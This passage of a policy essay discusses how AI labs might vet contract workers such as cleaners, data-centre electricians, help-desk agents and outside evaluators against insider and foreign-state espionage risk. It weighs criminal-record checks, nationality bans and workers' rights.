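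The same contract should forbid further subcontracting without the lab's written consent, and apply the same pay, training and appeal terms to any subcontractor the lab approves. It should also require the contractor to report attempted bribes within a day. If the lab punishes contractors for reporting, for instance by ending the contract, they will soon stop doing it.

### Four posts

For a night cleaner, the first step is to remove badge access to sensitive rooms and have someone clean those rooms in the afternoon under escort. The lab should then vet the cleaner for the remaining night work by checking their identity, work history and, where the law allows, recent convictions for offenses such as theft. A four-year-old conviction for drug possession has no obvious connection to the job. The cleaner should also have the phone number of a night manager who doesn't work for the guard firm.

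A **data-centre electrician** can shut down cooling or power and may work within reach of the machines that hold the model weights. It is difficult to cut this access because electricians need it to do their work. The lab could ask its contractor for a small roster of named electricians who meet the highest standard, and pay to keep them available. In an emergency, someone not on the roster could work beside an escort who understands electrical equipment. California treats a trade licence that the job requires as evidence that an old conviction isn't directly related to the job, although the licensing board won't have considered espionage. Training should concentrate on the habit of ringing the control room before switching anything off, however urgent the ticket looks.

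The **help-desk agent** is a better candidate for reduced access. If a lab employee has to approve every reset of a researcher's account, the agent's other work needs only the middle level of checks. A recent conviction for identity fraud would matter for this job, but one for a bar fight probably wouldn't. Managers should exclude the time spent verifying callers from the agent's speed targets.

When agents work from home, the person who logs in may not be the person the supplier hired. A lab can check identity through a video call with someone who has seen the agent's documents. This is slower than using software that judges faces and voices, but an agent with an unusual accent can explain a misunderstanding to a person. The California Civil Rights Department warns that systems which analyse tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate by race, national origin or disability.

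An **outside evaluator** often needs only the lightest check if the login gives access to one model for one task and then expires. If the work involves a dangerous unreleased model, the lab could move it to a supervised office and apply the higher standard there. Evaluators on online platforms may have the weakest legal position of the four groups. Title VII covers employees, not genuinely self-employed people, and a platform can close an account without giving a reason. The lab can require the platform to give reasons and hear appeals. It should also pay evaluators for the time they spend reporting a suspicious offer, because people paid by the task lose income while they write a report.

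### Pressure from a foreign state

Critics of considering nationality sometimes understate the security case for it. Some governments threaten relatives at home to control people abroad, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work. A loyal technician whose parents live within reach of such a government may face a threat that colleagues without family there do not. Vetting for past misconduct would not reveal this risk, because the technician hasn't done anything wrong.

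A nationality ban still deals with this badly. Suppose 100 of a lab's 2,000 support workers come from a country of concern, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming an insider, five times the chance for any other worker. The 100 would account for 0.5 expected insiders and the other 1,900 for 1.9. If the lab removed all 100, about 200 people would lose their jobs for every insider excluded, and nearly four fifths of the expected insiders would remain. A foreign intelligence service could also recruit someone else if its own nationals were excluded.

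States recruit agents who are not their own citizens. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen who had worked at Twitter, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had accepted a luxury watch and at least $300,000. David Smith, the guard who spied for Russia in Berlin, was British.

Civil-rights groups also cite the US Justice Department's China Initiative as a warning against suspecting people because of their nationality. The department launched the programme in 2018 to combat economic espionage, but several prosecutions of scientists of Chinese origin collapsed. It ended the programme in 2022, acknowledging a harmful perception that it treated people with ties to China differently. AI labs depend heavily on researchers born abroad, who will notice if a lab treats cleaners from their countries as suspects.

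The threat to the technician's parents remains despite the civil-rights argument. A lab can ask everyone in its most sensitive posts whether anyone has pressured them or their family, and whether a foreign official has contacted them about their work. That includes an American-born engineer whose spouse has family in Moscow. Since an honest answer could put a relative in danger, the lab should keep it confidential and have someone ready to help, including by contacting the authorities if the worker agrees.

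A technician under threat from a foreign state will come forward only if doing so doesn't end their career. The lab might move the technician to another post at the same pay, or make sure no single technician can deliver what the state wants. It can also act on specific evidence about one person. Some government contracts lawfully require citizenship, and a lab that takes such work can put it in a separate area instead of extending the requirement to the whole company.

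### Objections from unions and security managers

Trade unions have good reason to distrust private vetting. In 2009 Britain's data-protection regulator raided the Consulting Association, which kept secret files on 3,213 construction workers for more than 40 companies. Some files recorded union activity or complaints about safety. A worker who reported a hazard could lose the next job without learning why. A lab that asks contractors to report "concerning behaviour" could accidentally create similar files. It should therefore exclude union activity and complaints about working conditions from these reports, and let workers see their own files.

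Unions may also object that the lab is turning cleaners into unpaid guards. Paying cleaners for their training answers part of this objection. The lab should also make clear that cleaners are expected to report an intruder by phone, not confront one.

Security managers tend to worry that notices and appeals leave a dangerous person inside the building. For criminal records, a lab can mostly avoid this by withholding the badge until the process ends. The fair-chance deadlines apply to records, not conduct, so if a guard is copying keys, the lab can revoke the guard's access that evening and hold the hearing afterwards.

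Managers can reasonably object to the cost of a single standard for everyone who enters a server hall. The lab may have to pay a contractor to keep vetted electricians on call, or pay an engineer to escort an unvetted electrician for four hours. Some labs will be tempted to waive the rule when the cooling fails overnight, and they would do better to arrange an escort rota in advance.
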